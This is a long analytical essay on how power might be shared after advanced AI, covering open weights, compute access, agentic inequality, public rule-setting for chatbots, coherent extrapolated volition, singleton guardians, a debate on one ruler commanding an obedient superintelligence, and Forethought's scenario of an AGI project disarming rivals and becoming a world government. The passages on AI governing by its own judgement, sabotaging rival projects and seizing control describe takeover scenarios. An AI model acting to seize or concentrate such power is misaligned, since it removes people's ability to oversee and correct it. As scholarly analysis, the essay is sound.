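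An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. People who have a copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or gives in to a government. They can keep their questions private, train the model further on their own files, and remove a restriction they disagree with. (So can criminals, which is a large part of the argument over whether widely spread AI is safe.)

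However, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) points out that publishing a model's weights removes only one constraint. Users still need compute, engineering skill and experience, and richer users have more of all three. The owner of a large data centre can download the same model and run a million copies. The developer can also choose not to publish the next version.

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer, so most people would have to rent hardware or use a model that a company runs for them. Sharp and colleagues note that hosted models save people the cost and trouble of running their own, but leave them dependent on the provider. The provider decides when to update the model, whether customers may adapt it, and who may use it.

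Guaranteed access to compute would reduce that dependence by letting people run a model they choose themselves. For this to work, data centres would have to accept any lawful job, much as a telephone company has to connect any caller.

An equal share of the world's AI computing power would be small. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, which is one chip for every 500 of the world's 8 billion people, or just under three minutes of chip time a day each. A chip can produce a lot of text in three minutes because it handles many requests at once, but nobody could train a frontier model with that share. A million people who pooled their time would have 2,000 chips running around the clock. That could support a useful cooperative, but the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

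In practice, a guarantee of access to compute would presumably cover only part of the world's stock. If it covered a tenth, the owners would keep the other nine tenths, and they would still control the buildings, the power supply and the ability to shut the machines down. Sharp and colleagues add that forcing owners to share compute could take it away from large projects that benefit everyone.

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user with little supervision. It could find benefits the user is entitled to, fill in the forms, compare prices and haggle, which rich people already pay accountants, lawyers and assistants to do. It might even take part in politics. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have the time and attention for long public discussions.

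An agent gives its user this power only if it is loyal to the user, but most agents would run on a company's servers under the company's rules. As the law professor Gilad Abiri explains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's rules for its Claude models rank Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that build products with Claude, then the user's. Some limits are justified, since a user might ask for help with a crime, but the user of such a "personal" agent doesn't set them. Banks, software platforms and cloud companies can also restrict the agent by refusing to let it log in.

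### One agent against a thousand

Even if everyone had a loyal agent, some people would have better ones, or more of them. Sharp and colleagues call the resulting differences in power and outcomes "agentic inequality". They distinguish between availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent, which depends on its price, the law, and the person's language and skills. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and access to other software. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. If a company gave everyone a free basic agent, sold a cleverer one to those who could pay, and rented thousands to large firms, everyone would have an agent, but access to the most valuable uses would still be unequal.

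People with better tools have always had an advantage, but Sharp and colleagues think AI agents are different because someone who runs many of them has something closer to a workforce than a tool, and because agents will compete directly with each other.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of model quality in a small market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then bargained on the employees' behalf without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

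In the mixed markets, people with Opus each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to its results. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap things with colleagues, so the effect might be larger or smaller for mortgages and salaries. But the result is worrying because people who don't know they are losing won't switch agents or vote for a remedy.

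The number of agents can matter even when their quality is identical. Suppose a woman sues her former employer for unfair dismissal. Both sides use the same model, but she can afford only one agent and the employer runs a thousand. The court gives them two weeks to prepare. The employer hands over 500,000 pages of email, including three messages that together prove her case, and each agent can read 1,000 pages an hour. The employer's agents finish in half an hour. Her agent reads for all 336 hours and covers 67 percent of the pages. If it reads them in random order, it has about a 30 percent chance of finding all three messages (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67).

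The employer's agents can use their spare time to create work for her agent. Suppose they file 40 motions, and her agent needs six hours to answer each one. That takes 240 hours and leaves 96 for reading, enough to read only 19 percent of the email. Its chance of finding all three messages falls below 1 percent, even though it is just as capable as each of the employer's agents.

Now suppose she has ten agents. They answer the motions in 24 hours and read all the email in another 50. The employer still has a hundred times as many agents, but the extra ones no longer help it much. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing similar limits. When agents are very alike, their work overlaps, so each added agent helps less, although varied teams that coordinate well can do better. The court could also limit the number of motions.

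A decent minimum of AI access and sensible procedural rules could make a lawsuit reasonably fair without giving both sides equal numbers of AI agents. Even one AI agent may be an improvement for someone who can't afford a lawyer today. These measures are less reassuring for contests with no natural end, such as lobbying or political persuasion, where the richer side can always add more effort.

Sharp and colleagues discuss such a minimum as "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to a good enough AI agent. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. If it ran the only one, people might find it hard to switch to anything else, and anyone who sued the government would have to rely on the government's agent.

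### Letting the public write the rules

Even with better AI agents, the public would need a say in the rules to change who decides what all agents may do. AI companies have run small experiments in giving the public this say.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

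The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups of people with similar opinions. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, they scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, while one with 100 percent and 20 percent support would score only 0.2.

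The researchers then trained one model with the public's rules and another, otherwise identical, with Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The models performed equally well in language and mathematics, and the one with the public's rules showed slightly less social bias in all nine categories tested.

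The scoring method protected the minority but left out the hardest questions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, mentions one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to become a rule. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between rules. Participants could therefore agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, but settling disagreements is a large part of politics, and they had no way to do that.

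Two years later, OpenAI tried another method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It studied about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

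Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. In November 2025, several companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, took part in a similar consultation about AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

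Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had bound itself to follow the results. At the time of its experiment, Anthropic was using rules for Claude that its own employees had chosen. When it trained Claude 3 in 2024, it chose to add a principle on disability rights from the public's list. In January 2026 it published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Abiri objects that this document doesn't mention the experiment. He praises Anthropic for being open about its intentions, but argues that "publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs".

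He also points out that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and that the models it supplies to the US military may follow other rules. If the public could set rules only for consumer chatbots, it would have no say over some of the most dangerous uses.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests giving the public more power through a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates written by AI companies, researchers, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of its constitutions. Losing those contracts is a real incentive to comply, though a company with enough private customers could refuse.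 The average American adult would have about a one in 90,000 chance of a seat over a 60-year adult life, which would span 30 councils, so most people would have to trust that the members resembled them.

The council could say how models should behave, but not whether a company should build a more powerful one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to decide that. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect it from the people with the most to gain, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions if the owner of a large data centre refused to comply.

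## Central management by one authority that provides for everyone

Under central management, one authority, human or AI, holds final power and tries to use it for everyone's good. Some people favor this because they expect superintelligence to leave a single party in charge of the world whatever citizens' assemblies decide, and they would rather choose a good one than hope that none emerges.

The authority could be an AI that governs by its own judgement, but it might misunderstand what people want. It could also be a person or small group with a superintelligence that obeys them, but they might understand what people want and not care. A third possibility is an AI guardian that lets people run their own affairs and steps in only to block catastrophes, though it might be wrong about what counts as a catastrophe.

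### An AI that acts on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) worked out the best-known plan for an AI that governs. He starts with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision, but Fred wants the diamond, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper want his volition.

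Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everybody. The AI would predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. On Yudkowsky's account, Fred's volition does not include the murder.

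Such predictions are less trustworthy when a person's future wishes are hard to foresee, contradict each other, or could hardly be understood by the person today. The AI would allow for this, so a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent. The AI would also need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

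While writing the plan, Yudkowsky came to doubt that the starting design should contain all these rules, because a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. In the revised version, CEV would only have to work out what humanity wants to run next, which might be a different AI, a constitution, or nothing at all.

The plan treats people more equally than most governments do. Yudkowsky describes the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. He asks programmers who think their own values should win to imagine a terrorist who is about to program a superintelligence and is cautious enough to fear making a terrible moral mistake. Telling the terrorist to adopt their values would be useless, since he would tell them to adopt his. The best advice each could accept from the other is to distrust their present selves and include the whole world.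 Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give the terrorist.

However, having equal weight in the AI's predictions would not give people power over the AI. Someone who objected to a decision would be told that a wiser version of themselves agreed with it, and would have no way to check. Yudkowsky sees the danger when humans reason like this. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Humans predict each other badly and like to meddle, and he thinks an AI calls for different precautions. That may be right, but Fred would still have to trust the AI's accuracy when he thinks it is wrong.

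One safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who reviews the predicted outcome and either approves it or stops the AI. Yudkowsky is unsure about this too. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but still rejected the whole future because of interracial marriage. A judge who can veto a disaster can also veto moral progress, and might not be able to tell the two apart.

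Nobody knows how far people's wishes would agree. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing policy in mixed groups, and the organisers found that Republicans and Democrats moved much closer together. That is mildly encouraging for CEV, though the participants were citizens of one country who already accepted the same constitution. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that, without serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best futures, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value people could achieve. People can hit narrow targets when they aim at them, as engineers did with aircraft, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. But engineers learned from many crashes, and a civilisation that hands itself to a superintelligence may get only one attempt. CEV is so complicated that its supporters don't intend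 it for the first advanced AI.

### A guardian that mostly stays out of the way

Bostrom points out that a singleton needn't run anything in detail. A superintelligent one could be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. They could pursue as many conflicting aims as people do in a liberal democracy. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding its own powers. It could also stop things that no group can stop alone. His examples include arms races with new weapons, a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have used, and long-run evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes.

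A guardian is the form of central management that fits best with an egalitarian society, because people could still hold elections, own property in equal shares and debate everything else. Tegmark's gatekeeper, which blocks only rival superintelligences, is a narrow version of a guardian.

It is hard to decide what a guardian should block. Suppose its only job is to stop anyone from killing more than a million people. It would have to monitor every laboratory that could make a deadly virus and every data centre that could help design one, so it would already have a great deal of information about everyone. Yet if a general staged a coup that killed 300 people and permanently abolished elections, the guardian would do nothing, because the death toll would be far below a million.

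The guardian's designers could add permanent tyranny to the list, but the guardian would then have to decide which governments are tyrannies, and whether a party that has won five elections and rewritten the electoral law has become one. Its designers' theory of politics would bind everybody. If voters could amend the list, whoever won that vote would control the most powerful machine in the world, but if they couldn't, every mistake in the list would be permanent.

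### Herd and cousin_it on a human ruler

Having a human rule requires solving fewer philosophical problems than having an AI rule. Companies already train their models to follow instructions, so the first superintelligence may well obey whoever runs the project. In 2026, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, and a writer known as cousin_it debated whether it would be worse for a few people to have obedient superintelligence or for a great many people to have powerful AI of their own. Both thought these were bad options and would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that it follow human values in general rather than one person's orders. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month and still disagreed when they published.

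*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) starts from the premise that nearly everyone, including most powerful people, wishes others somewhat more good than harm. In the past, other motives often outweighed this slight goodwill. Russian nobles, for example, kept their serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles. But a ruler with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could make all his subjects richer than kings just by asking it to, and would hardly notice what he gave up.

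Herd also thinks the saying that power corrupts is mistaken, and that secure power probably "purifies". Most monarchs knew that if they lost the throne, a rival might kill them and torture their families, and the struggle for power made them worse. A ruler with no possible rival could stop being afraid. Herd expects such a ruler to behave better and then, over decades or centuries of reflection, to become a better person.

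Herd blames much of the remaining harm on ignorance. A Soviet party chief in the Ryazan region promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Honest advice from a superintelligence would have prevented that. Herd acknowledges that today's AI models are highly sycophantic, but he expects a superintelligence to flatter the ruler only if the ruler asks it to, and he thinks the ruler would remember having asked.

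Herd says he is very uncertain, but puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent and the chance that a truly horrible person gains control at 1 to 10 percent. Together these ranges cover every possibility, which is odd because he also lists cases in between, such as a ruler who demands adulation, erases whole cultures, or never recognises that some AI systems deserve moral concern. He thinks these would mostly be mild or temporary. The numbers are one careful person's guess, and the history behind them is fairly thin. He says everything he knows about late Russian serfdom comes from asking two AI models.

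cousin_it thinks that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler had more absolute power over them. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese in the same years, so his character can't explain the difference, but his power can. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch with a parliament, and in the Congo he answered to nobody. Herd replies that Leopold was after rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need people to collect. cousin_it's next example doesn't involve labour. The early United States had little need of Native Americans' work, and treated them terribly anyway. Herd replies that it wanted their land. A ruler so rich that he needed neither, cousin_it says, could create new creatures that he liked better than us. Or he might mean well and force his ideology on everyone, for example by putting gay people through conversion therapy.

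cousin_it also doesn't expect rulers to tolerate an honest adviser, because they have always preferred yes-men. He notes that the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A ruler whose AI always agreed with him could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less and less important. If there were several rulers, each would fall behind the others by spending resources on the public, so those who cared least about the public would tend to win.

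Herd answers that the competition would probably be brief, and that even 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would give people more than they have ever had. cousin_it disagrees because competitors can spend any amount of wealth on competing. They disagree partly because Herd has in mind a single ruler who has already won, while cousin_it is thinking of the struggle beforehand, which might never end. Herd accepts the risk largely because he thinks a world where many people have powerful AI would be much less stable than one with a single ruler.

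A reader of the debate disputed Herd's claim about moral growth. The reader argued that people often improve because something has gone wrong, and only after distraction has stopped working. A ruler with a superintelligence would have better distractions than anyone in history. He could ask it to help him become wiser, but the reader saw little reason he would. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulties or matures only if he requests it. The child might turn out well, but that would depend on his whims. An adult might also ask the AI to change him in some other way first, and end up with no wish to improve.

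Herd replied that his argument doesn't depend on anyone's values changing. A ruler who cares about people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer can tell the AI to make life better for them. This claim is much easier to defend than the one about purification, but it supports a less attractive future, because the subjects, though comfortable, would live under whatever moral opinions the ruler started with.

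### Giving when it costs almost nothing

The world economy produces roughly $14,000 a year for each person. If AI made it a thousand times larger and one ruler kept 99 percent, everyone else could still have about $140,000 a year each. So Herd requires little generosity from its ruler, and most people have some. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger who can't object. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of 616 versions of this experiment found that players gave away 28 percent of the money on average, and 36 percent of players gave nothing.

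The game seems to closely match the position of a ruler who needs nobody, but small changes in its rules greatly affect how many people give. The economist John List (2007) ran a version in which 71 percent of players gave something. When he also let players take up to $5 from the other person, only 10 percent gave anything. Many people who share under the ordinary rules seem to do so because they think they are expected to, and a ruler with absolute power would set the rules that create such expectations.

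The behavior of very rich people is weaker evidence. They could already give away large sums without living any worse, yet by *Forbes*'s count most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5 percent of their fortunes. Herd could fairly reply that his argument needs less than 5 percent, and that billionaires keep their money partly because they compete with each other.

But even with abundance, a ruler has reasons to withhold some things. He loses almost nothing by giving everyone a house and a doctor, but if he allows a free press, people may mock him, and if he allows elections, they may remove him. Status also stays scarce, since only one person can be the most admired in the world. In an experiment with 213 people, Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky (2012) let participants choose tasks for a partner, some of them degrading, such as barking like a dog. Participants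 who had power in a role that others looked down on chose more degrading tasks than the rest. Herd accepts that a completely safe ruler could still worry about what others think of him, but expects such a ruler to win approval by treating people well. Some rulers would do that, but others would punish people who mocked them.

### What experiments on power have found

The most famous study of power and cruelty is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped after six days of a planned two weeks because some guards had become abusive. Archive recordings and notes that Thibault Le Texier examined in 2019 show that the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with 15 men for the BBC, without such coaching, the guards were reluctant to use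 their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. So making people guards doesn't reliably make them cruel, which fits Herd's view somewhat better than the usual account of the Stanford experiment did.

Smaller effects have also failed to replicate. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues asked students to recall a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it looked backwards to others, compared with 12 percent of the other group. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's perspective. Their experiment had 57 participants. The Many Labs 3 project repeated it with students at 20 sites and found practically no difference between the groups.

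Experiments with real temptations give clearer results. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of dividing money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves, but this shrank the total. In a study with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second study, with 240 participants, people who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse over time too.

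This is evidence against the idea that power purifies people, although the leaders profited from each abuse and Herd's ruler wouldn't need to. An experiment by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) fits Herd's expectation better. They let students each take up to 10 points from a shared pool, at the risk of emptying it for everyone. Students who had thought about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who had thought about a time when they had power, people who cared a lot about being moral took about 5.5, and people who cared little took about 7.5. Power seemed to exaggerate the character each person already had. If that holds generally, the effect of giving someone power depends heavily on who gets it, as Herd also believes.

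None of these participants held secure or absolute power. They controlled small sums for about an hour while researchers watched. The experiments can show how easily a feeling of power changes what people do, but not how a person would change after a century in which nobody could refuse them.

### How much one autocrat matters

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They estimated that replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better, meaning better than about five-sixths of leaders, raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found a large effect in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints, but no clear effect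 in democracies.

William Easterly and Steven Pennings (2020) are more sceptical. Using methods developed to judge teachers by their pupils' results, they found that growth under a given leader is such a noisy measure that few leaders' records can be distinguished from luck. The two results are compatible, because autocrats can matter a lot as a group even if nobody can tell which of them were good. That would make it hard to choose a good one.

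Growth itself matters less for a ruler with superintelligence, because the AI would manage the economy. But a country's fate depends more on its ruler's personal qualities when nobody can restrain him. His values would then make the difference that a ruler's economic competence makes today.

Some direct evidence goes against Herd's claim that rulers improve with time. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) found that growth and institutions tended to get worse the longer dictators stayed in office, particularly in young states in Africa and the Near East. Those dictators were ageing and often fighting off rivals, so Herd could argue that insecurity caused the decline. Governments usually respond to threats with repression, which supports his argument.

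But a ruler's fear may be out of proportion to the danger he faces. Stalin had beaten his rivals in the party by 1929, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police executed about 680,000 people. A superintelligence could make a ruler safe, but a suspicious ruler might still not feel safe, particularly if he began to wonder whether someone had tampered with the superintelligence.

People do change for the better as they get older. A 2006 review of 92 longitudinal samples by Brent Roberts and colleagues found that adults tend to become more agreeable, more conscientious and emotionally steadier. One common explanation is that jobs, partners and children require these changes, but nobody could require them of an absolute ruler. Windfalls may even have the opposite effect. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) found that British lottery winners became more right-wing and less egalitarian, and that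 those who won more shifted further. Most of the wins and changes were small, but this is one of the few cases where researchers have observed people's views shift after luck made them more comfortable.

### Honest advice that a ruler can ignore

China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16 and 45 million people, is a good test of how far better information would have helped. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) showed that the countryside had kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. The government based its grain quotas on expected harvests and couldn't adjust them when the harvests failed. It took the largest shares from the most productive regions, and those regions then had the most deaths. Local officials made the famine worse by reporting imaginary harvests to please their superiors. An honest superintelligence would have known how much grain there was,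 so the famine supports Herd.

But Mao did receive a warning in July 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the policy. Mao dismissed Peng, began a campaign against people who shared Peng's opinion, and continued the policy, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine. Mao lacked good information partly because he punished people for giving it to him. An AI adviser can't be frightened into silence, but its owner can tell it which subjects he doesn't want to hear about. Herd thinks the kind of person who seizes power is unlikely to have the weakness of deliberately shutting out information, but Mao seized power and had that weakness.

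Good advice also helps only with some kinds of error. If a ruler already knows that his policy will starve ten million people and thinks the goal is worth it, he isn't making a factual mistake that an AI could correct. One commenter under Herd's essay argued that the difference between good and bad people is whether they would hurt someone for a small gain, and that removing the gain doesn't make anybody good. Herd answered that people who do bad things still usually have more empathy than sadism, which is probably true. Both could be right, in which case a ruler would treat people well until he found something he wanted more than that.

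Even a kind and attentive ruler might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a true superintelligence sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would want to follow them. If the ruler says only that life should get better, the AI has to decide what "better" means. The ruler has then handed most of the governing to the AI, without any of the care Yudkowsky took in deciding whose wishes it should follow.

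### Compared with an egalitarian future

A good central manager could probably make people richer and safer than a quarrelsome democracy would. It could ban a dangerous weapon at once, and nobody would waste resources on competing with it. cousin_it points out that India's great famines stopped when British rule ended, which is broadly true. But in 1989 Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that about every eight years it caused more extra deaths than China's great famine had. Voters and newspapers are much better at forcing a government to prevent a sudden disaster than at making it end chronic hunger. This weakness would matter less with AGI, because an egalitarian society would have the same machines as the manager and could also feed everyone cheaply. The manager would then only have an advantage in coordination.

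The gap is wider on freedom. A kind ruler might allow free speech, free movement and any way of life that harmed nobody, and his subjects might have more choices than people in rich democracies have now. But they would keep those freedoms only as long as he allowed them, so a careful subject would avoid annoying him even if he had never punished anyone. A narrow guardian would let people decide much more of ordinary life for themselves. CEV would too, if people's wiser selves wanted that, but the AI would determine whether they did.

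People in an egalitarian society would often make bad collective decisions, but they could reverse them. Under autocrats, bad decisions often stand until the ruler is gone. Jones and Olken (2009) studied 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 of which succeeded. They found that killing an autocrat, compared with a failed attempt, raised the probability of a move to democracy by about 13 percentage points. A superintelligence would stop assassins and might also cure old age, so its owner might never lose power. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it, which would show people alternatives, but a bad singleton would have no reason to do this.

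The danger from a bad ruler depends heavily on whether that ruler can be replaced. Suppose any ruler has a 5 percent chance of being truly horrible, which is the middle of Herd's range. Under one permanent ruler, the chance of permanent horror is then 5 percent. If a new ruler takes over every eight years, 20 will serve in 160 years, and the chance that at least one is horrible is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). But each horrible ruler leaves after eight years, so this world is far safer as long as nobody can cancel the next handover. If any ruler could use a superintelligence to stay for good, the chance of permanent horror would be 64 percent, and a single ruler from the start would look better. People who want regular elections after AGI therefore have to make sure that no winner can use AI to end elections.

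A ruling group would also reduce the risk, which is one reason Herd thinks a small cooperative group is safer than one person. If five people shared command and the AI obeyed only a majority, at least three would have to be horrible. If each had a 5 percent chance of being horrible, that would happen about once in 860 cases. This assumes that their characters are unrelated, but people who seize power together usually choose each other.

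### What would change minds

Researchers could test some of this fairly cheaply by putting one person in charge of a group's income for several months, making generosity free, and providing an AI adviser whose criticism can be turned off. If most people in charge kept the criticism on and became more generous over time, Herd's estimates would look more reasonable. If a third of them turned it off in the first week, his optimism about advice would be hard to defend. The stakes would be tiny compared with ruling the world, but the experiment would share one important feature with it, since nobody could remove the person in charge.

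Scholars have good records of coups, purges and political killings, and could use them to answer the narrower question of whether autocrats became gentler after their last serious rival died or fled. Stalin didn't, but one case is weak evidence. A clear pattern of relaxation across dozens of cases would be the strongest historical support Herd could get. If repression usually continued, fear would explain less of it than he thinks.

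CEV relies on predictions about people, which researchers could also test. They could have an AI predict which moral views each of a few thousand 20-year-olds will abandon by age 30, then survey the same people ten years later. They could also give two companies' models the same information about the same people and compare their predictions of what those people would want on reflection. If the predictions differed, choosing between the companies would also mean choosing whose version of humanity's wishes should rule.

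## A negotiated order between states

A ruler with a decisive lead doesn't need to bargain with anyone, so states that want a share of the future after AGI have to bargain while each of them could still lose. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will take everything. Both would probably prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss. But once one of them has won, it gains nothing by offering half to the other.

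The terms a country will accept depend on its odds of winning the race to artificial general intelligence. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning would consider an equal split a bad deal, unless it also feared that the race might lead to disasters such as a war or an AI that nobody can control. The United States is well ahead at present. In May 2025 it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Carnegie calls this lead fragile because American builders face a strained power grid, slow permits and political opposition while China is mobilising to catch up. A leading country that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to negotiate early.

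Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same American lead. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States to stay ahead by tightly limiting the chips China can buy. It thinks Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the export rules, and copying from American models. Export controls would let the United States keep its advantage, but they would leave China with strong reasons to race.

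### A project that turns into a government

The board of the first AGI project may end up governing the world without a coup if it controls the AGI. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a project whose AI improved fast enough might quickly build an army, disarm the other powers without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects and claim the resources of space. The project could choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models. Forethought admits that this scenario is speculative. It would require fast, sustained progress and a project that could do most of the work without outside suppliers.

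The chance that a project ends up ruling also depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its government has far more force at the start, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over. Nobody could take over a project run by a powerful state in this way, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, until they got a copy of the model. A project run by a group of governments whose countries contained the whole chip supply chain would face the fewest outside checks.

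Forethought nevertheless favours such a group, because if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A company has weaker protection. Its chief executive might outwit the board, or ignore it once the AGI worked, and company rules were not designed to restrain political power. Forethought also expects the government to step in eventually, so a private project would probably become a national one, in a hurry and without foreign partners.

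Forethought envisions a coalition of democracies under rules that expire after a set number of years. Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by population. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty, since otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought holds these views weakly. It argues only that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, and leaves open whether they are best overall.

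Giving each country a fixed share of the votes would at first avoid two problems, though it may look strange in a democracy. If every person had a vote, a country could gain power by multiplying its population, which might become easy once digital people existed. If every country had one vote, Forethought calculates, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed shares would stop matching populations as those populations changed. A country with 10 percent of the coalition's people would start with 10 percent of the votes. If its share of the people later fell to 1 percent, each of its citizens would have ten times the average voting power.

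### From one ruler to a hundred million people

Forethought gives several reasons for not letting the whole world vote. The United States is unlikely to agree to give up so much power, and pressure to do so might lead it to build AGI alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. The share was much lower in the countries most likely to join a project, but at 31 percent it is still a concern.

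Forethought concludes that moving away from autocracy does far more to increase the variety of moral views that count than extending representation to everyone in the world. One reason is that going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

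The arithmetic is right, since the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain have about 710 million people between them and the world has about eleven times as many. But treating every tenfold increase in the number of people with power as equally good has odd consequences. Replacing a dictator with a junta of ten generals, for example, would be as big an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to eight billion.

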